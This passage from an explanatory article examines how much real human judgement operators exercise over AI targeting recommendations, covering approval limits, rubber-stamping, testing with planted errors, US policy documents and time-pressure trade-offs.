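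Limiting the number of approvals per hour would give people time to review each target. A limit of 30 per officer, for example, would allow two minutes for each, though it could not ensure that officers spent that time examining the evidence. A cell of 20 people could then review only 600 of the 1,000 recommendations that Maven can reportedly produce in an hour. The software's ranking would determine which 400 had to wait, so people would have more say over each target they reviewed but less control over which targets reached them.

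Richard and colleagues advise recording when and why operators reject recommendations. They describe a hypothetical system that constantly reassigns tasks as units' circumstances change, so its output determines how many items each officer must watch. They argue that once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. An officer who would approve any recommendation has no influence on what happens, even though every order carries the officer's name.

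This is an argument illustrated by a scenario, not a measurement. A high approval rate alone does not prove the point because, as they note, approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine. Suppose a system is right 98 times in 100. An officer who catches three-quarters of its errors and accepts everything else will approve 98.5 percent of its recommendations, while one who never checks will approve 100 percent. In a shift of 100 decisions, the difference is one or two rejections.

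The two officers differ in what they would have done with a wrong recommendation. Commanders can find this out by planting known errors in exercises, much as airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If officers have to write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, approving becomes the easier choice, and the record meant to detect rubber-stamping would encourage it. Asking for a reason in a random sample of approvals would reduce this problem.

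### Official requirements and the shortage of time

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing and adequate training. But it covers weapon systems, so software that only lists targets for a headquarters may fall outside it.

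The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers military AI in general. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

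Neither document sets a minimum time for review or a maximum number of approvals. A force could therefore train its officers, give them a clear display and still send recommendations faster than the officers can check them. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, the time available is among the strongest predictors of how well people take over from an automated system, and it often matters more than experience.

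The main objection to almost all these remedies is that checks take time, and crews under threat have little of it. An air-defence crew with forty seconds cannot write down a first judgement, wait for another sensor and explain a rejection without risking that the missile arrives first.

One reply is that the enemy sets the deadline in only some of these decisions. The Patriot crew had about a minute because something seemed to be flying at them. The planners of the first day's strikes on Iran were short of time largely because their own commanders wanted an overwhelming assault. The Chinese ship was not attacking anyone. When the enemy isn't setting the deadline, a commander who says there is no time for a check has usually decided that speed matters more than catching the errors the check would find.

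A rough calculation shows when checking a system's recommendations is worth the delay. Suppose 10 of 100 recommended targets are wrong, a check catches half of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as letting a hostile target escape. The check then prevents five wrong strikes, which together are as bad as 50 escapes. If the delay lets a fifth of the 90 genuine targets escape, that is only 18 escapes, so the check is well worth making. It stops being worthwhile only if more than about 56 percent of the genuine targets escape. With incoming missiles, the delay might let nearly all of them through, and each might do far more harm than an escaped truck, so skipping the check can be the right decision.

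Officers can also do the checking before a raid by deciding which labels a crew may act on immediately, based on each label's record rather than the whole system's. Patriot's ballistic-missile label might have passed such a review, but not its anti-radiation-missile label. The weakness of this approach is that the enemy may change tactics after the review.

Some checks may also take very little time. Participants in the first convoy experiment took about eight seconds on average to decide, and those who saw the agent's reasons were not significantly slower than those who didn't. The simulation paused while they decided, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the convoy still moving and the danger approaching.

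If the operator cannot make even a quick check, their approval adds delay but no judgement. The force should then test and authorise the system as one that acts automatically, and give the operator a job they can do in the time available, such as stopping the engagement if a friendly aircraft appears.
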